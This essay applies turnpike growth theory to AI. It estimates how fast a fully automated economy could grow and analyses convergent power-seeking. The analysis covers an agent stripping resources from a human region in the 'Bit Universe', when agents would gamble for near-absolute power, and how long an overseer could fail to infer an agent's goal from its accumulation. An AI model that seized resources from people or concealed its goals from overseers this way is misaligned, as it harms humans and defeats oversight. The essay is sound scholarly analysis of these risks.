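Suppose there were only one sector, and each dollar of output required 45 cents of inputs, 6 cents of replacements and a capital stock of 80 cents. That would leave 49 cents for new capital, so the economy would grow at 49/80, or 0.61 a year. With 398 sectors, $g$ comes from an eigenvalue and the best mix from its eigenvector, as in the two-good economy. Binder's result for free labour, with plants running as they do now, also happens to be 0.61. At that rate, compounded continuously, output grows 1.84-fold in a year and doubles in 1.1 years.

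Robots and computers cost money, so Binder adds a sector for each. In his central case, a robot body costs \$30,000, works around the clock and replaces about four workers. A server costs \$425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers. The table shows annual growth rates, and each row includes the costs from the rows above it.

| | Plants run as now | Round-the-clock operation | No downtime at all |
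|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction takes time | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Round-the-clock operation still includes stops for maintenance and cooling, as in a wartime emergency. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns.

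Construction delays matter more in a fast-growing economy because the materials could have been used to produce more capital elsewhere. At a growth rate of 0.66, concrete that goes into a factory half a year before it opens could have become 39% more capital in the meantime, so it is 39% more expensive in Binder's model.

The cost of automated labour matters more than Binder's article suggests. He writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. But by his own figures, if plants run as they do now, that increase cuts growth from 0.56 to 0.33 a year and lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years. The estimate he relies on for the computing needed to match a human brain has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude.

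Binder used coarser tables, with 45 sectors, to compare the US with 17 other industrial countries. Growth with free labour ranges from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data he distrusts.

### What the economy would make

The mix on the von Neumann path differs greatly from what the US produces today.

| Sector | Share of output today | Share on the von Neumann path |
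|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

The first six sectors grow from a tenth of output to more than three fifths. Robots and data centres together account for less than 2%, so an AI system on this path would spend far more on buildings and machine tools than on copies of itself. The shares are in today's prices, which would change a great deal as the economy shifted, so Binder puts more weight on the ratios, such as the 16-fold rise in machinery's share and the fourfold rise in construction's.

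This is the mix for an economy that reinvests everything. If people consume part of the output, the economy also has to make what they want, and the mix depends on their tastes. How much they consume depends on $\theta$, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. In Binder's model the best growth rate for a planner with a running goal is

$$\frac{\lambda-r}{\theta},$$

where $\lambda$ is the growth rate with full reinvestment and $r$ is the discount rate. The last row of his growth table corresponds to a discount rate of 10% and a $\theta$ of 1.5. With no downtime, for instance, $(0.95-0.10)/1.5$ is 0.57. A very patient planner with a $\theta$ of 1 would reinvest nearly everything, and one with a $\theta$ of 2 about half. Most estimates for people lie between these two values.

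Consumption also has an extreme effect on how sensitive the calculated growth rate is to errors in the tables, as Kogelschatz shows in *Bounds and Sensitivity of Growth Rates in an Input Output-Model with Consumption*. The margin of error for an economy without consumption therefore doesn't apply to one with consumption.

### Getting there from today's economy

The US has too few machine builders and metalworks to start on the von Neumann path. Binder modelled the transition with a coarser table of 71 sectors, because searching for the best plan with the full table was too slow. In the model, a planner decides at each moment how much of each sector's capacity to use and where to build more. No sector can produce more than its plants allow, and people keep consuming exactly what they consume today.

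Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities take the longest of the important sectors because they are already large and need a lot of capital to expand. Binder uses utilities as a measure of the whole economy.

| Years until utilities reach | Free labour | Robots and computing cost money | The same, round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's output | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
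| 4 times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

With free labour, the first doubling takes 4.1 years, the second 1.7 and the third 1.4. A doubling would take 1.2 years on the von Neumann path of the 71-sector economy. So the opening phase lasts several years here, a length the turnpike theorems don't specify.

With round-the-clock operation, a plausible construction lag lengthens the first doubling from 2.4 years to about 4. Tearing down existing buildings for parts shortens that by a few months at most, because most buildings are in use and much of the rest is housing, which is little help in building factories. Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up the doubling, because the limit is then how fast the machine builders can expand.

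In a separate, simpler model, a small investment is enough to start the process. The economy's output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of GDP a year into a self-reproducing automated sector, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%. The smaller sector needs more doublings to catch up, but each takes only about a year.

### Do different targets share the path?

Binder writes that the planner could maximise electricity or the number of shoes, and that the choice hardly matters. He takes this from the turnpike theorem. His computations do not test this claim, because they all give the planner the same target of ending with as much as possible of the fastest-growing mix. In the terms of Radner's theorem, the target bundle is the turnpike itself, so the planner heads for it and has no need to leave it at the end.

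The runs therefore show how quickly an economy can reach the turnpike when that is the goal. To test whether targets matter, Binder could run the model from the same starting point, once with shoes as the target and once with electricity, and compare the two economies year by year. If the theorem's conditions hold, the two would be close together for most of a long enough plan, but the theorem doesn't specify how long the plan must be. If turning a machine-building economy into a shoe-making one took as long as the opening phase, a ten-year plan would have little or no middle phase.

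Radner's own proof also can't show that Binder's economy converges to the von Neumann path, because each sector has only one production method, so all the sectors in use on that path break even, as in the original two-good economy. The theorems by McKenzie and Tsukui for input-output systems are closer to Binder's model, but he does not check whether it meets their conditions. One of these conditions rules out permanent cycles, and an economy that comes close to cycling can converge very slowly.

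Binder also writes, in his footnote on the theorem, that "any long-term optimal plan" spends most of its time at the maximum growth rate. That is too broad, since planners with running goals usually have a different turnpike. The problem doesn't arise in his main runs because he holds consumption at today's level, so it becomes a tiny share of a growing economy. In the runs where consumption grows, people want more of everything in today's proportions. None of the runs compares planners with different running goals.

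### A turnpike that moves

Von Neumann also assumed that natural resources never run short, and automation doesn't make this true. Binder thinks metals are a minor problem, because poorer ores would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 and abundant aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses.

Oil would be harder to supply, because building enough capital for an economy four times the size of today's would use up most of the remaining reserves. An economy growing at 0.79 a year would reach that size in 21 months. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on this scale would be catastrophic for the climate. If the economy ran on electricity instead, at costs projected for 2030, Binder puts its growth at 0.50 a year with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar power and four hours of battery storage. When a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours is not nearly enough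 for a reliable supply, Binder agreed. With these technologies, an economy with a reliable solar supply would therefore grow at less than 0.45 a year.

So the oil-based turnpike wouldn't last. A planner who foresaw the shortage would start building the power plants early, and the best path would follow a mix that shifts over time.

Fast growth also changes which production methods are best. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billion-fold during the life of a machine that lasts 30 years, so it makes sense to build cheap machines that wear out sooner. Cheap robot labour also favours older methods. A steel mill of 1947 employed many more workers than one of 2017 but tied up less capital per tonne. According to Binder, the growth rate that US production methods would allow with free labour has more than halved since 1947, because industry has replaced workers with equipment.

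He therefore recalculated the growth rate with existing and historical methods. With round-the-clock operation and detailed construction lags, the starting figure is 0.68 a year. Leaving out offices, payroll departments and everything else that exists only for human staff raises it to 0.88. Better management, less durable equipment and more labour-intensive methods bring it to 1.28. A separate calculation, in which many industries can use the best method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017, gives figures as high as 1.7 to 1.8. His central estimate is between 1 and 2, or a doubling every four to eight months. He is most confident about the adjustment for offices, and warns that the numbers for labour-intensive methods are extrapolated from small changes in wages to a huge one.

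The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* turns to energy. A sector's payback time is how long its capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need. No economy that depends on the sector can grow faster than one divided by this time. For today's power plants, the payback time is a month. For present-day solar farms in an all-electric economy, it is 1.57 years, which limits growth to 0.64 a year. The whole economy would grow at 0.48, compared with 1.15 on today's energy supply. (Neither figure includes construction lags.)

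Binder then designs a solar power system meant to last one year instead of 25. With storage and 1,000-kilometre power lines, it could in about 10 days produce the energy needed to copy itself. The system could double in 16 days, counting delays and the energy needed to build the factories. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI says this is the only public example it can think of that works out how fast a specific technology could grow under explicit assumptions about AI.

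The design relies on a type of solar cell that no company yet makes on a large scale. It also covers just energy, and even free energy would raise the growth rate of today's economy only from 1.15 to about 1.5. Binder thinks that robots, vehicles and chips, with their long supply chains, could limit growth more, but does not estimate how much.

### Demand, bottlenecks and likelihood

A reader of the first essay argued that as long as humans stay in control, the economy can grow only as fast as people want more things, and asked, "who is buying a car every other day?" Similarly, Radner's theorem does not cover the planner who wants only fifty ships.

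Binder answers that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But a tenfold increase is a little over three doublings, which would keep the economy on the turnpike for about four years once it got there. His argument from competition could justify growth for much longer. If two equal countries can grow at 0.80 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first is more than twice as large after two years. Other readers suggested arms races, or projects to remake the world to fit an ideology. The sceptic replied that these are special scenarios, not the normal course of an economy. The input-output tables have no bearing on this dispute, because it is about goals.

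Another reader expected advanced chips to be the bottleneck. Binder, writing as djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that the economy could offset slow deliveries by building more chip factories. He added that he had not looked into this in detail, and that his tables might hide a chip shortage inside a larger sector. He also accepted that growth could slow sharply if AI workers needed a thousand times more computing than he assumes, though he expects costs to fall quickly.

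Trammell and Korinek (2023) also conclude, in their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (since revised), that automating all production would dramatically raise growth, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough by itself. Binder's calculation, which assumes no new research, fits the first conclusion and adds an estimate of the growth rate and the mix. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) reached a similar speed by other methods in *The Industrial Explosion*. They tentatively estimate that self-replicating robots could double in number in about a year with current physical technology, whereas the latest doubling of the world's robots took six years.

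None of this makes full automation likely. Grilo (2026) writes in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) considers three paths for AI up to 2030. In the most modest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to yearly GDP growth. Binder accepts that growth may be slow, but says that predicting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen.

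He does argue that if humans still had to do one task in 20 and left the rest to machines, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. He expects AI to have taken over the remaining tasks by then, but this is a guess about technology that the tables can't confirm.

Governments might also forbid the process. Binder thinks a lasting ban is unlikely because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours, so at least one would allow them. This argument assumes several rivals who can't hold one another to an agreement, while the turnpike theorem he cites assumes a single planner who owns the entire economy.

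## Is there one bundle of resources that serves every goal?

Binder's planner can start by building machines whether the goal is shoes or electricity, because machines can help to make both shoe factories and power stations. A planner who wanted something that machines can't help to make would have no reason to build them. Whether one bundle of resources serves every goal therefore depends on which goods in an economy help to make which others.

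### Why the turnpike contains every good

A group of goods is self-sufficient if producers can make everything in it without using anything from outside it. An economy is irreducible if no smaller group of its goods is self-sufficient. Growth in such an economy requires every good, directly or through suppliers. The two-good economy in the earlier sections is irreducible because making either good uses up some of both.

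QuantEcon's online lecture *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* gives the theorem that an irreducible economy has only one equilibrium growth factor. Such an economy also produces every good on its fastest balanced path. It has to reproduce whatever it uses on this path, so the goods it makes there form a self-sufficient group, and in an irreducible economy the only such group is the full set of goods. The turnpike stock therefore contains some of every good a target might include. Radner's proof needs this because its comparison path follows the turnpike to the end, when the wanted goods are taken from the stock.

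Even an irreducible economy may have several mixes that grow fastest. Suppose the two-good economy gains a technique that makes a unit of good 1 from 0.35 units of good 1 and 0.2 of good 2. Every mix of good 1 to good 2 from 1:1 to 2:1 can then double every period. Panek calls such a family of paths a "multilane turnpike". His theorem shows that long plans stay close to this family, but planners with different targets may follow different paths within it.

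If the economy is not irreducible, planners with different goals may build up entirely different goods. Suppose that each good is made only from itself, and that good 1 doubles each period while good 2 grows 1.5-fold. The fastest-growing stock is pure good 1, but an agent that wants only good 2 never builds any good 1, because it can't be turned into good 2. Radner's proof fails here because the comparison path ends with no good 2, and so sets no limit on the time the agent's best path spends away from the turnpike.

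An agent that wants equal amounts of both goods after 20 periods has to start with 99.7% of its stock in good 2, because good 2 grows more slowly. Halfway through, good 2 still makes up 95% of the stock.

QuantEcon also works through a six-good economy from a textbook by David Gale. Four of the goods can grow together by 26% per period, but the total amount of the other two can never increase. An agent that wants one of those two gains nothing from the growth of the other four.

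### What conversion changes

Now suppose that at the end of the horizon, the agent can turn 10 units of good 1 into 1 unit of good 2 without losing any time. It starts with one unit of material that it can make into either good. If it chooses good 2, it has $1.5^T$ units after $T$ periods. If it chooses good 1 and converts everything at the end, it has $2^T/10$ units of good 2. Building good 1 is better if

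$$\left(\tfrac43\right)^T>10,$$

which is true when the horizon exceeds 8 periods. At 8 periods the two plans are almost level, with about 25.6 units each. At 20 periods, the agent gets 104,858 units by building good 1 first and 3,325 by building good 2 from the start.

A worse conversion rate only lengthens the horizon over which the detour becomes better. If it takes 100 units of good 1 to make one unit of good 2, the detour is better over 17 periods or more, and if it takes a million, over 49 or more. Delay has a similar effect. If conversion at 10 to 1 takes five periods, during which the material doesn't grow, the detour is better over 21 periods or more, instead of 9.

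A limit on how much the agent can convert is more serious. If it can convert at most 1,000 units of good 1 per period, even the best plan yields only about 3.5 times as much good 2 as building good 2 from the start, however long the horizon. Without the limit, the advantage after 50 periods would be more than 170,000-fold. With the limit, the agent would hold mainly good 2 for most of a long plan, because extra good 1 is of little use once the agent is converting as much as it can. Similarly, more steel is of little use to someone who wants ships but has only one shipyard, unless some of the steel can be used to build more shipyards.

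This economy is still not irreducible, because good 1 grows without good 2. The shared path requires only a way to convert the fast-growing goods into each target. The conversion can be very wasteful, as long as the share lost doesn't rise with the horizon and the process can handle the whole stock.

### Taking from regions the agent does not care about

In these examples, the agent owns everything it might use. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, ask when an agent would take resources from a place it doesn't care about. They divide the universe into regions. In each period, the agent takes an action in every region, and the resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. An action may use up resources or produce new ones, and whatever is left returns to a common pool. The agent has an end goal, which is to maximise the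 sum of the values it assigns to each region's final state.

A "cheap lunch" is a course of action in a region that always returns the resources put into it and at some point adds new ones. If an agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there would let it achieve more elsewhere than it could without the region's resources, then every optimal plan takes something from the region. The same holds for an agent that cares about the region, if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. If the resources wouldn't help but a cheap lunch wouldn't get in the way, at least one optimal plan still takes them.

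"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" describes a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy, and can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a region with four 0s, while humans live in another region with four 1s. If it leaves the humans alone, it has to destroy two of its own bits to turn the other two into 1s. If it destroys the four human bits instead, it can turn all four of its own into 1s.

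Now suppose the agent values each 1 in the human region at $w$ and each 1 in its own region at 1. Leaving the humans alone is worth $2+4w$, and destroying their bits is worth 4, so the agent destroys them if $w$ is below ½ and leaves them alone if it is above ½. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that, whatever its values, their agent does not leave the human region alone. The case where $w$ is above ½ is an exception, because the region is already as the agent wants it. They would not expect such a match by accident, since they regard human preferences as complicated and independent of the agent's.

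The theorems show only that the agent takes something from a region, perhaps a single unit, whereas in the Bit Universe example it may strip the whole region. They also assume that what the region yields is useful elsewhere. In the economy with two separate goods, an agent that wants good 2 could leave a region full of good 1 untouched forever. The agent can act in every region at once, so taking resources from one never keeps it from a better opportunity in another.

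The definition of a cheap lunch is also narrower than the paper's example suggests. The example is solar panels that eventually generate as much energy as was used to make them. But the definition requires each step to return everything put into it, so panels qualify only if they do this within one period.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer people who expect powerful AI systems to trade with humans or ignore them. In the model, the agent trades only if it can't gain more by force or other means. It also doesn't spare the Earth merely because space contains more energy, since it can take from both. Each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, so anyone who expects the agent to stay away must argue that collecting this energy takes more resources than it yields.

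Thorstad finds it plausible but unsurprising that agents treat badly what they don't care about. He gives the example that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. He also objects that the weight $w$ on the human region comes from outside the model. If designers set it high enough, the agent would bring resources into the human region from elsewhere. But how high it must be depends on what else the agent could do with the resources. If each 1 in the agent's own region were worth 10 instead, the threshold for $w$ would rise from ½ to 5.

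Resources in the Bit Universe don't compound. If resources can reproduce, their growth may eventually outweigh a fixed concern for a region. Suppose an agent would give up at most 1,000 units of its final stock to keep a region intact, and the region contains one unit that could double every period. After ten periods that unit would become 1,024, so an agent with a horizon of at least ten periods would take it. As in the turnpike argument, growth outweighs a fixed loss when the horizon is long enough.

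The argument depends on how the agent values its stock. If it values the logarithm of its final stock and already has one unit, taking the region's unit doubles that stock. Doubling adds 0.69 to the value over any horizon, so a longer plan makes the agent no more willing to take the unit. Thorstad uses "rapid swamping" for agents that value some achievable goal enough to outweigh disempowering humanity. He argues that known errors in training don't show that developers will produce agents this extreme.

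### When can we rank positions by power?

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) describes an agent's position by the set of probability distributions over final outcomes that the agent could bring about from there, rather than by regions or goods. We know almost nothing about the agent's goal, only that the agent maximises expected utility, that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes, and that every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite.

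Tarsney then defines three strengths of instrumental convergence for a ranking of positions. Under weak convergence, an agent choosing between two ranked positions is at least as likely to choose the higher one as the lower. Under strict convergence it is more likely to choose the higher one, and under absolute convergence it is certain to. Each condition must hold for every probability distribution over the possible goals, within the limits above.

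For example, suppose an agent faces three equally likely outcomes and can't change their probabilities. In a better position, it could move 10 percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. Every agent that isn't indifferent among the outcomes prefers this position, so convergence is absolute. If the agent could only move probability from the third outcome to the first, some agents would have no use for the ability but none would be worse off, so convergence would be strict but not absolute.

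The agents may also accept a risk to gain this power. An agent that wants only one of the three outcomes would accept up to a 23% chance of an outcome it does not want in order to be able to move 10 points freely. An agent equally happy with two of them would accept only up to 13%. So even if every agent wants more power, they may differ greatly in how much risk they would accept to get it.

Survival fits the framework because an agent that survives can usually bring about the same outcome as if it had died, by doing nothing. Free information fits because the agent can ignore it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might widen an agent's options in every direction, but admits that this involves "quite a bit of idealization". Most real choices open some options and close others, so neither alternative gives the agent all the options that the other does.

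Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of such positions by the number or range of their options can work for all distributions of goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the others at 8.3%.

Suppose there are ten equally likely outcomes. In one position an agent can rule out any one of them, and in another it can raise the chance of any one to 25%. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first position, where it is certain to be satisfied, to the second, where its chance is 92%. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 25% rather than 11%. Which position gives more power therefore depends on whether agents are mostly easy or hard to please. POWER, the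 measure of Turner and colleagues, avoids this difficulty only by averaging over a chosen distribution of goals.

In an irreducible economy, turnpike theory comes closer to a ranking of resources that holds for every goal, because it considers fewer goals. In the original two-good economy, what a long plan can achieve depends almost entirely on the scarcer good at the start, whatever final mix the planner wants. Planners would therefore swap 100 units of good 1 and 60 of good 2 for 70 units of each, whichever good they want. They rank starting stocks almost identically because they share a technology, whereas agents with arbitrary goals have no such common ranking.

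### Why near-absolute power is easier to predict

Tarsney argues that his results are more useful for predicting agents that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power includes every other kind of power, so there is no need to compare different kinds. No agent prefers another position, however easy or hard the agent is to please. Slightly less than absolute power is almost as attractive, because small changes in the available probabilities change expected utility only slightly.

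The prediction still depends on what the agent risks. Suppose each agent in the previous example can currently raise the probability of one outcome to 25%, and a failed attempt to gain absolute power would leave it with an outcome it doesn't want. The agent that is hard to please tries if the attempt has more than a 25% chance of success, while the one that is easy to please tries only if the chance is above 92%, because it already expects to do well. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be relatively uninformative about AI systems in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is dangerous and even the most powerful agents don't come close to absolute power.

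A long horizon could make great power easier to reach, since a small stock of resources that keeps doubling eventually becomes large. But this depends on what the stock consists of and whether the agent can use it to control the outcomes it cares about.

### Money, energy, computing, knowledge and influence

The conversion example suggests judging the usual candidates for a general resource by what an agent can convert each one into, how much it loses in the conversion, and whether other people have to cooperate.

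| Resource | What it can become | Main loss in conversion | Dependence on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Anything for sale | Large purchases drive up prices | High: sellers must accept it |
| Energy | Motion, heat, computation and, with materials, physical goods | Waste heat | Low once the agent controls the source and its equipment |
| Computing power | Plans, designs and predictions | The electricity becomes heat | High unless the agent makes its own chips and electricity |
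| Knowledge | Better use of other resources | Much of it suits only some purposes | Low once learned |
| Political influence | Permission, laws and other people's work | Support for one cause may not carry over to another | Almost total |

Money can be exchanged for the widest range of things as long as other people want it. A planner who owned a whole economy, as in Radner's theorem, would have no use for money because there would be nobody to pay. An agent that planned to drive out everyone else would therefore have to exchange its money for physical resources first. Nobody might be able to sell it enough of them at once, which is the problem of the limited converter.

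Energy's usefulness depends less on others, but using it takes suitable equipment. An engine that runs on heat at 300 °C in surroundings at 20 °C can turn at most 49% of the heat into work, however well designed it is. This loss doesn't hinder a long plan, because it takes the same share of a large stock as of a small one. Shortages of the materials or machines needed to use the energy matter more.

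Computing power is useful for almost any goal that requires planning, but building a bridge still takes steel, however good the plan. Using knowledge doesn't use it up, so an agent can apply one design in a million factories. In Tarsney's framework, free information never reduces an agent's options. But research usually takes time and equipment, which an agent may do better to use directly on its goal. Knowing how to breed sheep also helps with fewer goals than knowing how to generate electricity.

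Political influence can provide things that the other resources can't, such as a legal right to build on someone's land. It is also the hardest to store, since supporters can change their minds. One person's gain in influence doesn't have to be another's loss. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking for it. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the order. They can't all have that power once they want different toppings and insist on them.

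None of the candidates passes all three tests, and an agent usually needs several candidates together. An economy on a turnpike solves this problem by holding goods in the right proportions. Binder's fastest-growing mix is mostly construction, metals and machinery, with only a small share of data centres. It suits goals that need large amounts of manufactured goods, but not necessarily goals that need votes or friendship.

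### Goals for which the bundle is little use

Arbital defines a convergent strategy as one that contains the best policies for most goals with a compact description. The definition allows exceptions, some of which are easy to describe.

An agent may want a unique object, such as an original painting. No factory can make another, so the painting is like the goods in Gale's economy whose total never increases. General resources help the agent buy it, but if the owner has set a price, the agent has no reason to gather more than that amount. If the owner plans an auction, the agent needs more than the other bidders. If they keep doubling their wealth, the agent has to do the same, even though it wants only one painting. The agent also has to buy before the painting is lost or goes to someone else, even if gathering resources for longer would be profitable.

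Other agents may want to preserve something as it is. An agent that wants an old forest to stay unchanged can't use the forest's wood, but it may gather resources elsewhere to fight fires and keep loggers out. How much it needs depends on the threats to the forest. The more of the world it wants to preserve, the fewer places it can take resources from. If it wants the whole Earth to stay unchanged, even building a solar farm in a desert sets back its goal.

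A goal of not growing conflicts directly with the turnpike. If an agent wants to use no more than 10 units of resources in any period, the fastest-growing path violates that goal once its stock passes 10, and a longer horizon adds more periods of violation. If the agent only wanted to be small at the end, it could grow first and then discard the surplus. An agent that wants nobody else to grow either may need considerable power to stop them.

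Finally, an agent may care how it reaches a result. A climber who wants to reach a summit on foot has no use for a helicopter, though money for boots and food may still help. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do, but this one illustrates how a goal can limit the means of reaching it.

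Tarsney considers agents that intrinsically dislike seeking power. If such a dislike can be arbitrarily strong, no ranking is absolutely convergent, because some agents will refuse the more powerful position. He thinks weak and strict convergence may still hold, because if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it seems as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake as to be averse to it. This reasoning no longer applies if developers succeed in training systems to avoid seeking power.

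We can describe caring about how a good is made as caring about which goods count. Suppose the agent that wants good 2 accepts only units grown from good 2, as a gardener might want only apples from her own trees. Units of good 2 made from good 1 are then worthless to it, even if nobody else could tell the difference. The conversion rate no longer matters, and the agent never builds good 1, however long its horizon.

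## Can an observer read an agent's goal while it accumulates?

The gardener who accepts only apples from her own trees is easy to recognise, because she never builds the faster-growing good. An agent that does build it could have almost any goal, so the conditions that put agents with different goals on a shared path also make those goals hard to infer from their behaviour. We can use turnpike theory to calculate how long the goals stay hard to infer.

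### The last few periods

Suppose an observer watches the two planners in the two-good economy, one of whom wants only good 1 at the end and the other only good 2. The observer knows the technology and the final date, and can tell two stocks apart if their shares of good 1 differ by at least one percentage point. The planners' shares differ by 42 points one period before the end, and by 16, 6.5, 2.6, 1.05 and 0.4 points two to six periods before the end. The observer can therefore first tell the planners apart five periods before the end.

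In general, suppose the gap is $G$ at the end and shrinks by a factor $q$ with each step back. An observer who can detect a difference of $e$ can distinguish the goals only when the number of periods left is at most

$$\frac{\ln(G/e)}{\ln(1/q)}.$$

The horizon does not appear in this formula, so a longer plan only lengthens the time during which the goals look the same. In the two-good economy, where $q$ is about 0.4, instruments ten times as precise would let an observer tell the goals apart only two and a half periods earlier.

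| Smallest difference the observer can detect | Periods before the end when the goals separate | Value of the stocks, as a share of their final value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2 | 1/4 |
| 1 point | 5 | 1/32 |
| 0.1 points | 7 | 1/128 |
| 0.01 points | 10 | 1/1,024 |
| A millionth of a point | 20 | About 1/1,000,000 |

An observer who can measure to within one point can tell the goals apart while most of the growth is still to come. But in a plan of 100 periods, the stocks have already doubled about 95 times by then.

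Watching for longer doesn't help much either. If each measurement has an independent random error, the information it contains about the goal is proportional to the square of the gap. The square in each period is 0.16 times the square in the next, and $1+0.16+0.16^2+\dots$ is only 1.19. All the earlier measurements together therefore add no more information than making the latest one 9% more precise would.

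An observer who doesn't know the final date is worse off, because a small surplus of good 1 could mean that the agent wants good 1 and has an even number of periods left, or that it wants good 2 and has an odd number left. But observers can tell goals apart much earlier in economies that converge slowly. In the economy where making each good takes mostly the other good and very little of itself, the one-point observer can tell the planners apart 115 periods before the end.

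In the two-good economy, the early differences are tiny but never zero. In Markov decision processes with discounting, they can be exactly zero, because long plans begin with the same actions whatever the end reward. Piunovskiy (2021), in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*, points out that this is guaranteed only if the best action for an endless plan is unique in every state. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.9, the plans share every action before the last 43 periods. An observer who initially sees a 10% chance that the agent is seeking a particular end reward should still see a 10% chance after a thousand such periods. If two actions are equally good, however, the end reward can determine which one the agent takes, however distant the end is. The agent's choices between equally good actions may then reveal more about its goal than its important choices do.

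### What resources are worth to the agent

In the two-good economy, knowing the rate at which a planner would trade small amounts of one good for the other would reveal even less about its goal than knowing its stocks. If both planners start with 100 units of good 1 and 60 of good 2, then after one period both would swap a unit of good 1 for four units of good 2. After two periods, both would swap it for 0.92 units. These rates depend on the technology and on which good was scarce at the start. They are the same for both planners until the final date, when the good each planner doesn't want becomes worthless to it.

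In control problems, the internal prices also converge in the middle of a long plan, as the exponential inequality implies. Older turnpike theorems, according to Trélat and Zuazua, covered only the path of the state. Esteve, Kouhkouh and colleagues (2020), in *The turnpike property and the long-time behavior of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation*, proved a related result for linear systems with quadratic running costs. Over a long horizon $T$, the lowest possible cost from a state $x$ approaches

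$$W(x)+cT+\lambda.$$

Here $W(x)$ is the cost of getting from $x$ to the turnpike, $cT$ is the cost of staying there, and $\lambda$ is the cost of leaving it at the end. The end goal affects only $\lambda$, which is the same for every starting state.

The same thing happens in the simplest control problem, where the total cost is the squared state plus the squared speed, added up over time. With 10 units of time left, starting at 3 instead of 1 raises the total cost by 7.998 if the target is 5, and by 7.982 if the target is 50. The total cost of starting at 1 is about 26 for the first target and 2,501 for the second. So an observer could learn something about the target from the agent's estimate of its total cost, but very little from its comparisons between states.

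An observer could learn much more from a stored description of the target. If an agent works out a complete plan, an observer who can read it can see the target in the last steps long before the agent carries them out. But an agent that has only learned which resources to gather may have no such plan. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of a language model trained on tasks with automatically checkable answers, warns that convergent behaviour does not establish a corresponding internal goal, and that telling them apart requires looking inside the model. But Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that probes for goals depend on what we take a model's internal states to mean.

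### What behaviour can reveal about rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. There are always many, including the function that is zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats every alternative by a margin. This rules out the zero function, but it doesn't show that the chosen function is the agent's own.

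*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) identifies exactly which changes to a reward function leave optimal behaviour the same. We can multiply all rewards by the same positive number, or make a bad option worse. If an action has several possible outcomes, we can raise the reward for one and lower it for another, as long as the expected reward stays the same. If we see only what the agent does, we can also change the rewards in states it never visits, provided going there doesn't become worthwhile.

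A less obvious change is potential shaping. We give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and add

$$\beta\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\beta$ is the discount factor. For example, let $\Phi$ be the agent's wealth and $\beta$ be 0.9. Going from 10 units of wealth to 12 then earns a bonus of 0.8, so the agent appears to value wealth for its own sake. But holding 12 units costs 1.2 per period, and spending them all costs 12. If wealth can't grow without limit, these bonuses and charges add up to the same discounted total for every endless plan. The agent therefore behaves exactly as if it cared only about what it buys.

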